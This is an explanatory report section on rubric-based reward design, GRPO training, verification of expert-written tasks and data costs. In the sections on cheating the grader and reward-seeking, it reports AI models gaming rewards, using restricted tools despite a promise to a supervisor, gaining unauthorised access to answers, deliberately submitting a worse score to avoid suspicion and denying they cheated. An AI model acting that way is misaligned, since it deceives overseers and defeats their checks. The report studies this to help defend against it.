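Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested two methods at Scale AI. In the first, the grader checks each criterion separately and a program computes

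r = Σ w(j) c(j) / Σ w(j)

where w(j) is the weight of criterion j, and c(j) is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the weight of all the criteria. A mathematics problem with one known answer is a special case. Its rubric has a single criterion, so the reward is always 1 or 0.

In the second method, the grader reads the answer and the whole list of criteria, then gives one score from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. Each criterion has a label such as "essential" or "optional", so nobody has to choose numerical weights, but the score doesn't show which criteria the answer failed. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall with this method. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune.

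Both methods rely on criteria written for each task. The team also tried giving every prompt the same four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, but this worked less well because they missed what individual prompts required.

The weighted sum is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), which describes how a criterion with a wider spread of scores can count for more than its weight implies. Suppose a grader gives partial scores instead of a yes or no, with 0.9 for a memo that states the right figure and 0.1 for one that doesn't, but 0.6 for a clear explanation and 0.4 for an unclear one. Even with equal weights, the figure counts four times as much as the explanation.

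### When the wrong memo scores higher

The covenant case has two essential criteria (the ratio of 3.64 and the conclusion that Harrow breached the covenant), one important criterion (the limit on the add-back), one optional criterion and one pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues weight these levels at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so the five criteria total 3.9. They phrase pitfalls positively, so a memo earns the 0.9 if it does not say that the bank can demand immediate repayment.

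Suppose memo A gives the right ratio and explains the limit on the add-back, but misreads the covenant's maximum as 3.75 and concludes that Harrow complied. It doesn't mention repayment. It meets one essential criterion, the important one and the pitfall criterion:

(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3.9 = 0.67

Memo B gives the right ratio and concludes that Harrow breached the covenant. It doesn't explain the add-back, and it wrongly tells the bank to demand its money at once. It meets both essential criteria and nothing else:

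(1.0 + 1.0) / 3.9 = 0.51

Both memos have serious faults, but A gives the wrong answer to the analyst's main question. A bank that relied on it would do nothing about a real breach. B's advice on repayment is dangerous too, though a lawyer would probably catch it before the bank sent a demand. An expert could reasonably prefer B, but the formula ranks A higher because its points on lesser criteria make up for failing an essential one.

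Phrasing the pitfall positively also gives a blank page a score of 0.9 / 3.9, or 0.23. Some rubrics deduct points instead. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which negative weights reduce the points earned but don't count towards the total available. With the original weights from the covenant rubric (10, 9, 6, 2 and −8), a blank page scores 0, but memo A still ranks first, with 16/27 (0.59) to memo B's 11/27 (0.41).

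Developers could give the essential criteria more weight. If the other weights stay the same, B scores higher than A once each essential criterion is worth more than 1.6. A longer rubric would need a higher weight, because it has more non-essential criteria to offset.

A gate is more dependable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, uses a similar rule:

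r = G × Σ w(j) c(j) / Σ w(j)

where G is 1 if the answer meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. With a gate on the two essential criteria, memo A scores 0 and memo B keeps its 0.51. If the bank considers an early demand for repayment just as unacceptable, the author can make that criterion mandatory as well, and both memos score 0.

A plain sum also ignores how the criteria depend on each other, as *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out. A memo that accepted the certificate's ratio of 3.23, which is below the limit, but still declared a breach would earn full credit for its conclusion. The paper's method maps these dependencies and accounts for them in the reward.

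### How GRPO learns from the scores

The rewards then go to a training algorithm, often group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the grader scores each one. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average:

A(i) = (r(i) − m) / s

Here r(i) is the reward for attempt i, m is the group's mean reward and s is the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result, A(i), is called the advantage. Training makes the whole attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

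Suppose the policy writes four memos about Harrow, including the two above. The other two, C and D, copy the certificate's 3.23 and conclude that Harrow complied, so they earn only the 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall.

| Memo | Weighted sum | Advantage | With a gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right ratio, wrong conclusion | 0.67 | +1.37 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B: right conclusion, bad advice | 0.51 | +0.55 | 0.51 | +1.73 |
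| C and D: copy the certificate | 0.23 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training with the weighted sum mainly reinforces memos like A, while training with the gate reinforces only memos like B. Because each memo gets a single advantage, however many criteria the rubric has, the weighted sum makes A's wrong conclusion more likely along with its correct ratio.

Only differences in reward within the group affect the advantages. Dividing all the rewards by 3.9 doesn't change the advantages, because it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation, s, equally. (The scale does matter in versions of GRPO that don't divide by s.) A criterion that every attempt meets, or every attempt fails, has no effect either.

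A gate can do harm here. Without memo B, every gated reward in the example would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing. A would still have a higher weighted sum than C and D, which is useful early in training because the policy at least found the amendment letter when it wrote A.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens with a reward of 0 or 1. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts all get the same reward with probability

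p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the policy gets a task right 10% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight will have the same result in 43% of groups. Using sixteen attempts reduces this to about 19% but doubles the work of generating and grading them. A very easy task, with a 90% success rate, wastes just as many attempts.

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion is usually too strict for training a weak model. If a policy had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, it would meet all of them in only 36% of attempts. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the strongest model met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks. A gate on two or three essential criteria is a reasonable compromise, provided the policy sometimes passes it.

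### Six ways to train on the same subject

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric-based training with other training methods on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physicians' criteria for scoring the answers. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 3,500 prompts, then scored each version's answers to 1,000 other prompts against the physicians' criteria.

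One version was trained to imitate expert answers, and the others were trained with reinforcement learning, using a small OpenAI model as the grader. For the versions that used a rubric, the grader read all the criteria and gave one overall score.

| Training method | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
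| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" rating against a reference answer, but the gap in their table is only 0.3 percentage points, which doesn't support the claim. In a related test, nearly the same rubric method scored 32.4%. Rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter model also led to a slightly higher score than those written by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family (31.9% against 31.1%). Differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean nothing. The 1.1-point gap between the two best methods isn't much stronger evidence, and Gunjal and colleagues call those two methods comparable.

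Adding a reference answer to the plain rating raised the score by 7.8 points, and replacing the plain rating with a model-written rubric raised it by 8.1. Doing both raised it by 12.0, less than the sum of the two gains, probably because the reference answer and the rubric give the grader some of the same information about what a good answer contains.

Training a model to imitate experts' answers did worst. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's own human-written answers don't score highly against the physicians' criteria. Perhaps physicians writing an answer leave out many points that they would include in a list of everything a good answer should cover. A model trained to copy these answers would learn to leave out those points too. Reference answers were still useful when a model turned them into criteria, because the model could add points the answers had missed.

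Physicians' criteria had no measurable advantage over criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer. If that holds more widely, an expert who has written a good answer may not need to write the full rubric as well. The experiment is weaker evidence that an expert has to write the answer. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the model trained on them scored 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o's training had presumably covered much of what the answers contained. The training of today's models covers even more medicine, but it may cover much less about an unpublished amendment to a loan agreement.

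HealthBench also favoured rubric training, since its scores came from a checklist too. The team also used GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The best rubric method's relative gain over plain ratings was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Some of what the policy learned carried over, but the larger gain on HealthBench may partly reflect practice at writing answers that satisfy checklists.

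### Answers, criteria or both

Yu and colleagues' experiment helps separate the value of rewarding a correct answer from the value of rewarding further criteria. They trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model at Huawei on questions about images. They rewarded one version only for the correct final answer, and the other also for details and reasoning steps listed in a rubric that several leading AI models had drafted.

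The starting model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. On three sets of training questions, checking only the final answer raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, while using rubrics raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking the final answer, and the rubric method added 0.8 to 1.7 points. That extra gain can't be credited to the criteria alone, because the rubric method also used the gate and rescaled any scores that were too close together. All the final scores are probably a little high, because the team used the same benchmarks to choose the best of several saved copies of each version.

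The design makes the grader harder to fool. Where a criterion requires a particular value, such as a time, the grader model only extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The grader model never receives the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reading the answer. On 250 answers written to trick it, the grader gave undeserved credit at a rate of 18.0%, compared with 22.4% when it could see more, including the correct values, and 21.2% without the program's check. This is a useful improvement, but 18.0% is still high when training gives a policy thousands of attempts that could exploit the reward.

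Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, tested how far a small amount of expert judgement can go. Their policy had 1.7 billion parameters and learned to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria, which a grader model scores 0, 1 or 2:

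R(expert) = Σ w(j) s(j) / 2

The weights are 0.35 for keeping the meaning, 0.25 for naming the key people or things, 0.25 for adding specific terms and 0.15 for clean wording. A rewrite with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 2 would earn 0.35 + 0.125 + 0 + 0.15, or 0.625. The team checked the grader against expert grades it had set aside, then combined this reward with one based on the search results:

R = a R(retrieval) + (1 − a) R(expert)

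The table shows how often the right document appeared in the top three results, and how many groups of eight attempts contained different rewards.

| Reward | Answer in top three | Groups with different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | Not applicable |
| Success or failure only | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Detailed search score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Detailed search score and expert rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

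The detailed search score gave the policy far more groups to learn from, but the results were no better than with the original questions. Adding the expert rubric raised the success rate by about two points. The gain hardly changed as the rubric's share of the reward went from 15% to 45%. Two other grader models, which didn't use the rubric, also rated the final answers slightly higher.

This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget for experts, but it is weak evidence about finance. Bansal and colleagues had financial documents in mind, but they trained and tested the policy on Natural Questions, a public collection of general questions. The search score also relied on known answers to those questions. The team didn't try a rubric that a model wrote without the experts' help, so the experiment can't show that the experts were necessary. Four shared criteria may have been enough because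 every task was the same kind of rewriting, but memos on different loans would need different figures and conclusions.

Experts can also contribute indirectly, through documents they have already written. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta (2026) had AI agents write legal questions and rubrics from court opinions and other public legal documents. A 4-billion-parameter policy attempted each question five times. The agents' first drafts were often too hard. The average score was 0.159, and on many questions almost every attempt scored zero. The same model wrote and judged the questions, revising them until it rated them suitable for GRPO. This raised the average to 0.283 and made the scores for each question more varied.

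The team then tested the policy on the legal part of PRBench, whose rubrics come from legal experts. Its score rose from 0.280 to 0.377 after training on 2,800 of the first drafts, and to 0.441 after training on 2,800 revised questions. A model with about a hundred times as many parameters scored 0.404 without this training. A small model can learn a lot of law from model-written rubrics, and the difficulty of the questions matters a great deal. But a much larger model wrote and graded the tasks, so the result doesn't show that the best models could improve in this way.

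Expert-written rubrics also work as rewards, although the published tests are small. *BankerToolBench* (2026) used 80 investment-banking tasks for training and 20 for testing. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.01 to 0.13, and a 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.03 to 0.12. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with expert-checked criteria, and the test score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers used the same test prompts to pick the best of ten saved copies of the model, so the true gain may be smaller. Neither experiment trained the same model on model-written rubrics for comparison.

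### What model-written rubrics leave out

Tkachenko and colleagues tested model-written rubrics by measuring how well the rubrics' rankings of answers from eight models correlated with expert rubrics' rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no relationship. The best method averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, with 0.388 on HealthBench and 0.516 on PRBench. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for faults that rubric missed and removes misleading ones.

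Despite this modest agreement, the rubrics were useful for training. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 20.5% higher, in relative terms, on new HealthBench prompts graded by the physicians' criteria. Ranking the eight models may be a harder test, because several were very capable and their answers may have differed only slightly. A small model's attempts probably vary more, so a rough rubric can still separate the better ones from the worse. If so, expert criteria would become more valuable as the policy improves.

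Finance rubrics often omit the correct values. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared its generated rubrics with expert ones on three benchmarks. Its own rubrics contained the expert's criterion with the right value in 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% of cases. Other methods named most of the experts' criteria but left out the values. For the Harrow memo, a rubric without the value might include the criterion "calculates the ratio correctly". If the grader trusted the certificate, training would then reward the wrong answer.

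A reference answer fixes this problem, because the model can copy 3.64 into the criterion. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, notes that generated rubrics have fallen short of expert ones, but that the models in those comparisons had no reference solution, which may explain the shortfall. In Surge AI's expert-written tasks about documents, each criterion includes the expected value, and the grader model checks one criterion at a time (*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, 2026).

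Specialised work is harder for a model to cover from general knowledge. In *FinProBench* (2026), rubrics based on real professional documents scored 90.7% for 30 conventional finance roles, while rubrics based only on a prompt scored 89.2%. For 27 specialised roles, the scores were 99.1% and 78.0%. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated generated rubrics for software agents only slightly below expert-designed ones. The generated rubrics mainly missed unusual cases, such as a website that limits how many requests an agent can make.

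A missing criterion can do more damage in training than in a test, because the policy has many chances to exploit it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a better grader didn't solve this problem when the rubric left out important kinds of failure.

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics. For a task like the covenant memo, the expert's time is probably best spent first on the reference answer, then on deciding which mistakes would make the memo unusable. A model can turn the answer into most of the criteria, but it may not treat wrongly clearing Harrow as worse for the bank than leaving out the £1.6 million.

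This division of work still needs a direct test on professional tasks. Of these training experiments, only the one by Gunjal and colleagues compared expert-written with model-written rubrics, and it used a small model and health questions. *SoK* proposes comparing generated rubrics, before and after expert revision, with rubrics that experts wrote independently and with a grader that has no rubric. Training one model on each kind of rubric, with the same number of expert hours, would show whether those hours are better spent on answers or on criteria.

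## Checking expert tasks before training on them

A faulty task can train the policy to make mistakes. If the reference memo for Harrow Packaging gave the ratio as 3.46 instead of 3.64, training would discourage every correct memo.

A thorough check has five steps. A second expert does the job without seeing the answer, several experts grade the same attempts, and the developers compare the automatic grader with those experts. They then have strong models try to get a high score by cheating. Finally, they run the policy on the task many times to measure how difficult it is.

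### Solving the task blind

The second expert gets the brief and the folder, but not the reference answer or the rubric. If the second expert on the Harrow task also gets 3.64, the answer is probably right and the documents contain enough to reach it. If the second expert gets 3.23, they need to discuss the difference with the analyst who wrote the task. The second expert may have overlooked the amendment letter, in which case the task is sound but difficult, or the analyst may have forgotten to put the letter in the folder.

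Suppose the author and the solver each get the answer wrong 10% of the time, independently. Both are right on 81% of tasks and both are wrong on 1%. Even if they always made the same mistake when both were wrong, an answer they agreed on would be right about 99% of the time. They disagree on the other 18%, and the author is wrong in half of those cases.

In practice their errors are not fully independent. The Harrow task, for example, contains a trap that any banker in a hurry could fall into, including the one who wrote the task.

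GPQA, a 2023 set of difficult science questions, suggests how often qualified people differ. Experts who held or were working towards doctorates wrote the questions, and others in the same field then attempted them. The second group gave the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the solvers later recognised. Blind solving can't show who was right in the remaining quarter of cases, so someone has to investigate each one.

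A blind solution also shows that the task is possible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task the model never passes may be impossible unless another person has solved it blind.

### Grading the same answers

Next, two or more experts apply the rubric to the same attempts without seeing each other's marks. The attempts should include mediocre ones, because experts will agree about an excellent memo or a blank page even if the criteria are badly worded.

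*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much researchers agree on the quality of proposals for AI safety research, a subject with few definite answers. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, because discussing a proposal tends to bring the two members of a pair into agreement.

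Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for revised judgements in which researchers had marked their confidence as "strong". Those made up 65 of the 353 comparisons, so the team had to set aside about four fifths of its data to get preferences that other researchers tended to share.

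Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements came from misreading a proposal and others from different views of whether a technique would work. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may not resolve a difference of view. A task author who finds such a difference can narrow the criterion, accept both answers or drop the task. However, keeping only the tasks everyone agrees on leaves the hardest professional judgements out of the training data.

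### Comparing the grader with the experts

The automatic grader then marks the same answers as the experts. High overall agreement can hide the errors that matter most, which are wrong answers that pass. Suppose the policy succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the grader passes every success but also 2% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts there are 20 successes, and about 20 of the 980 failures also pass. The grader is right 98% of the time, yet about half of the rewards go to wrong answers. Developers therefore need to count false passes separately, especially on tasks that the policy rarely solves.

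The meaning of a grader's accuracy score also depends on who supplied the correct verdicts. Yu and colleagues trained a grader that reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria, but the verdicts it had to match came from several leading models, so the figure doesn't show how often an expert would agree with the grader.

At 95% accuracy per criterion, the grader would make at least one mistake on 64% of answers to a task with 20 criteria, if the mistakes were independent. Random mistakes mostly average out over many attempts, but consistent ones don't, because a policy that finds an answer the grader always overrates will produce more similar answers.

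### Trying to cheat the grader

Reward hacking in software can be very simple. If a coding task gives full marks when the test suite reports no failures, the policy can earn them by adding a line that skips the failing tests, without fixing the bug.

A policy can exploit checks on written work in similar ways. Suppose a program checks the Harrow memo by searching for "3.64". The policy could list the ratio under every possible reading of the contract, including 3.23, 3.61 and 3.64, without saying which one applies. The memo would pass but be useless to the bank. The author can prevent this by requiring the memo to state a single ratio as its conclusion.

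Interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to such tricks was the most important quality of a task. One founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". A sensible test is to instruct a strong model to get the highest score it can without doing the work, then have an expert read the attempts that scored best.

Checkers cannot rely on a model to admit cheating, or on a suspiciously high score to reveal it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. One Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

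Reviewers can also miss a cheat because it is rare at first. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the company deliberately gave a model a flawed reward. The model, which had about a billion parameters, wrote short texts and received a hidden bonus for using one particular word. When the texts were stories about an ancient forest and the word was "Tuesday", the word appeared in 0.16% of stories before training. A reviewer who read 100 of those stories would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it. After 100 training steps, it appeared in 47.7% of stories and was still becoming more common. "Copper", which started at 0.31%, reached half of the stories in 45 steps.

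Some obvious remedies made things worse. In another experiment the bonus word was "silver", and the researchers told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. The word took over after 41 steps, compared with 64 without the instruction. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals may have made related words more likely. A three-billion-parameter model showed the same effect, but weaker. Much larger models follow instructions better, so they might behave differently.

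### Models that learn to please the grader

A policy can also learn reward-seeking, which is more general than a single trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking, but it need not have any beliefs about a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a model that does what its developers want.

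The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

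gap = (share of compact loops when the grader prefers them) − (share of compact loops when the user prefers them)

If the first copy wrote compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user's preference instead would have a negative gap. The test needs two copies because any model trained on thousands of documents about compact loops may write more of them, regardless of who the documents say likes them.

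Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. Gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, then tests honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

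To check that the gap measured what they intended, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to reward hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. This result should concern suppliers of training tasks most, because it suggests that rewarding a model for cheating on some tasks makes it more attentive to graders on others. A batch of badly checked tasks could therefore harm the model's behaviour well beyond the jobs those tasks cover.

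The evidence is limited because the trend in o3 varied from test to test, the model is now old, and safety training might have changed its behaviour. Reading a model's reasoning is also not a complete safeguard. Two o3 versions acted to satisfy the grader in 39–42% of transcripts from tests designed to encourage this, but mentioned the grader in only 30–32%.

### Measuring difficulty

Difficulty is measured by the share of attempts that pass, and it depends on the policy as much as on the task. The policy learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails, because no attempt scores above the group's average.

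Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026 wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task with pass rate p produces at least one success in n rollouts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

| True pass rate | At least one success in 64 | At least one success in 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 27% | 47% |

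With 64 rollouts, the test would reject about a quarter of the tasks the policy solves 2% of the time and accept about a quarter of those it solves only 0.5% of the time. With 128 rollouts, it would reject far fewer usable tasks but accept more of the very hard ones.

At the other end, one interviewee suggested discarding a task once the policy passes it about 70% of the time. Such a task can still teach the policy something, because a group of eight attempts has a 94% chance of including both successes and failures, compared with 15% at a 2% pass rate. The reason to discard it is that the policy has less left to learn from it, and the computing time could go to a harder task.

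Developers also want tasks that range in difficulty. One person described a mixture in which the policy never passes some tasks, passes some 5% of the time and passes others 30% of the time. As the policy improves on the easier tasks, some of those it never passed become possible.

Difficulty also affects reward hacking. In the experiments with "silver", the model also had to follow visible rules, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. Prime Intellect kept the planted bonus the same and changed how the reward counted those rules.

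| What the visible reward required | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every check | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Passing the easiest check | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check | 1 from the start | 51 |
| A good average over all the checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| A good average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

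The hack spread fastest where honest effort could not raise the score, either because the task was nearly impossible or because the model had already mastered it. A plausible explanation is that when the visible rules give every attempt the same score, only the bonus word separates them, though this result comes from just one very small model.

Selecting tasks by difficulty can also raise the proportion that contain errors. Yu and colleagues had their starting model attempt each question eight times, and kept only the questions on which at least one attempt failed an essential criterion. For one collection, this left 9,551 of 38,870 questions. The rule removes questions that are too easy, but it keeps those with a wrong reference answer, because correct attempts at them fail.

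Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have wrong answers, and the filter discards three quarters of the sound ones as too easy. About 238 sound tasks remain along with all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 17%. This is a good reason to have an expert solve the hardest tasks blind, even if the budget doesn't cover all of them.

### Whether credentials secure quality

*Humanity's Last Exam*, published in 2025, is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written to defeat AI models. Most of the question writers were academics or held advanced degrees. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. Specialists reviewed the rest, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes.

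Later in 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions that contained no images. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably neither a gas nor chemically inert.

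The exam's organisers responded by reviewing the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and their experts disputed about 18% of the answers. They had already estimated 15.4% for the whole public set, and argued that this much disagreement is normal for difficult expert material. They have a point, since a conflict with one published paper doesn't prove an answer wrong. But even an error rate near the lower estimate would be a serious problem in training, because the model would be rewarded for giving the wrong answers.

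Credentials also can't show who did the work. A researcher at a smaller laboratory asked Barber and Denain how a company can make sure that its contractors aren't just using language models. Barber and Denain don't say how often this happens. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts, a task for which the researchers wanted human writing. This estimate is weak evidence about well-paid lawyers and bankers in 2026, who have more to lose but also much better models to copy from.

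Answers pasted from a chatbot undermine the other checks. If the task's author and the blind solver ask the same chatbot, they may agree on its mistake, and the calculation that an agreed answer is 99% reliable no longer holds. The laboratory also loses the expert knowledge it is paying for. Developers can ask for working notes and earlier drafts, or interview the author about the task. They can also run the brief through the main chatbots and compare the results with what the contractor sent in.

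Expertise is still necessary, because only a banker would think of the trap in the amendment letter. But one founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", and that the hard part is managing them and controlling quality. A developer choosing between suppliers would learn more from blind-solving results than from the task writers' degrees.

### Whether models can do the checking

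Models already do some of this work well. On Mercor's office tasks, the model grader matched experts on 98.5% of judgements, many of them about whether an answer contained a particular figure. Judging whether a piece of work is worth doing is much harder for models.

Baig and colleagues used their researchers' scores to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had to have scored the proposals at least two points apart and be strongly confident about both after discussion. The team estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal as the first 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the first researcher 60% of the time.

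Even that 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the best of the 19 models tested would typically have scored about 60% if all of them had guessed independently on the 92 pairs. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which counts against pure luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests for AI agents.

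Part of the problem is that the models applied a different standard. The proposals were answers to short questions about research, and judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models focused on this anyway. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of the two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

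The comparison with people is not entirely even, because the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals with a colleague. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, so their choices are a rough standard. A model could judge the proposals better than they did and still score badly.

Models do much better when an experiment can answer the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and asked them to design a series of experiments, which a separate coding model carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the strongest human attempts with 2.3 times less computing for experiments, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. That ability would help a model solve a task blind or find ways to cheat a grader, but it doesn't show that the model can tell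 a good task from a bad one.

A developer can directly measure how well a model checks tasks by planting errors in them. The developer starts with 100 tasks that experts have already solved blind and changes something in half of them: swapping two digits in a reference answer, removing a document from the folder, or adding a criterion that the brief never mentioned. The model's detection rate is the share of altered tasks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered tasks it flags. If the model catches nearly all the swapped digits but few of the unfair criteria, the developer could leave arithmetic to the model and have the experts check the criteria.

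## What each kind of data costs

An hour of simulated driving costs a tiny fraction of a cent, while one expert task can cost thousands of dollars. Vendors and AI laboratories rarely publish their contracts, so most known prices come from interviews, job advertisements and press reports. Estimates of the cost of a labelled frame or a comparison also depend on assumptions about wages and working speed.

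### Cost per unit

A lidar frame in Waymo's first dataset contains about fifty cuboids. If we assume that an annotator earns $5 an hour and needs 10 seconds per cuboid, because software carries most boxes over from the previous frame, labelling the frame takes a little over eight minutes and costs about 70 cents in wages. The auto-labeller that Fan and colleagues built in 2023 is far cheaper. It processes a 20-second recording of 200 frames in 46 seconds, which costs about a hundredth of a cent per frame if we also assume that a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour.

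The cost of a preference comparison depends on how much the rater has to review. According to *Feeding the machine*, the data vendor Surge AI paid raters around $30 an hour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make and would have cost about 3 cents each at that rate. Comparing two chatbot answers carefully might take five minutes and cost $2.50. GDPval's experts needed more than an hour to compare two finished pieces of work, so at $125 an hour each comparison would cost more than $125.

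People in Nigeria have earned $15 an hour by filming their housework as demonstrations. The title of 易's report on Chinese factory workers gives a rate of 10 yuan an hour, about $1.40. The rate is probably this low because the workers also receive their normal wages. Much of the footage is unusable. *Open-HumanWAM* kept 48% of its video, so at $15 an hour of filming, a usable hour costs $31. Teleoperation costs more per movement because robots are slow. By *HumanScale*'s counts, an hour of robot recordings contains about 80 movements and an hour of human video about 450. At $15 an hour, a movement costs 19 cents by teleoperation and 3 cents on video, excluding the cost of the robot.

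Simulation is the cheapest source once the simulator exists. A full run of GIGAFLOW, the self-play driving simulator, costs under $8,000 and produces about 9,500 years, or 83 million hours, of simulated driving.

| Unit | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar frame labelled by hand | $0.70 | Assumed wage of $5 an hour and 10 seconds per box |
| Lidar frame labelled by a program | $0.0001 | Speed reported in 2023, assumed $2 per processor hour |
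| Comparison of two chatbot answers | $2.50 | Pay of $30 an hour reported in 2025, assumed five minutes |
| Usable hour of home video | $31 | Pay of $15 an hour, with 48% of footage kept |
| Hour of simulated driving | $0.0001 | Running cost reported in 2025 |
| Expert task | $1,500 | Assumed 12 hours at $125 an hour |

Most of these figures cover only wages or computing time. They leave out managers, software and the vendor's profit, which can cost more than the work itself.

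### From twelve hours to a price

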